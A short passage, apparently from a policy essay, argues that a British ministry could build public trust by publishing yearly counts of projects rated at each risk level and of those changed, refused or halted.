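A government could do more to show that its process restrains projects. Each year, the British ministry could publish how many projects it had rated at each level of risk, and how many it had changed, refused or halted. An enemy would learn little from these totals. If the ministry had reviewed hundreds of projects without ever refusing or substantially changing one, the critics would have a strong case.
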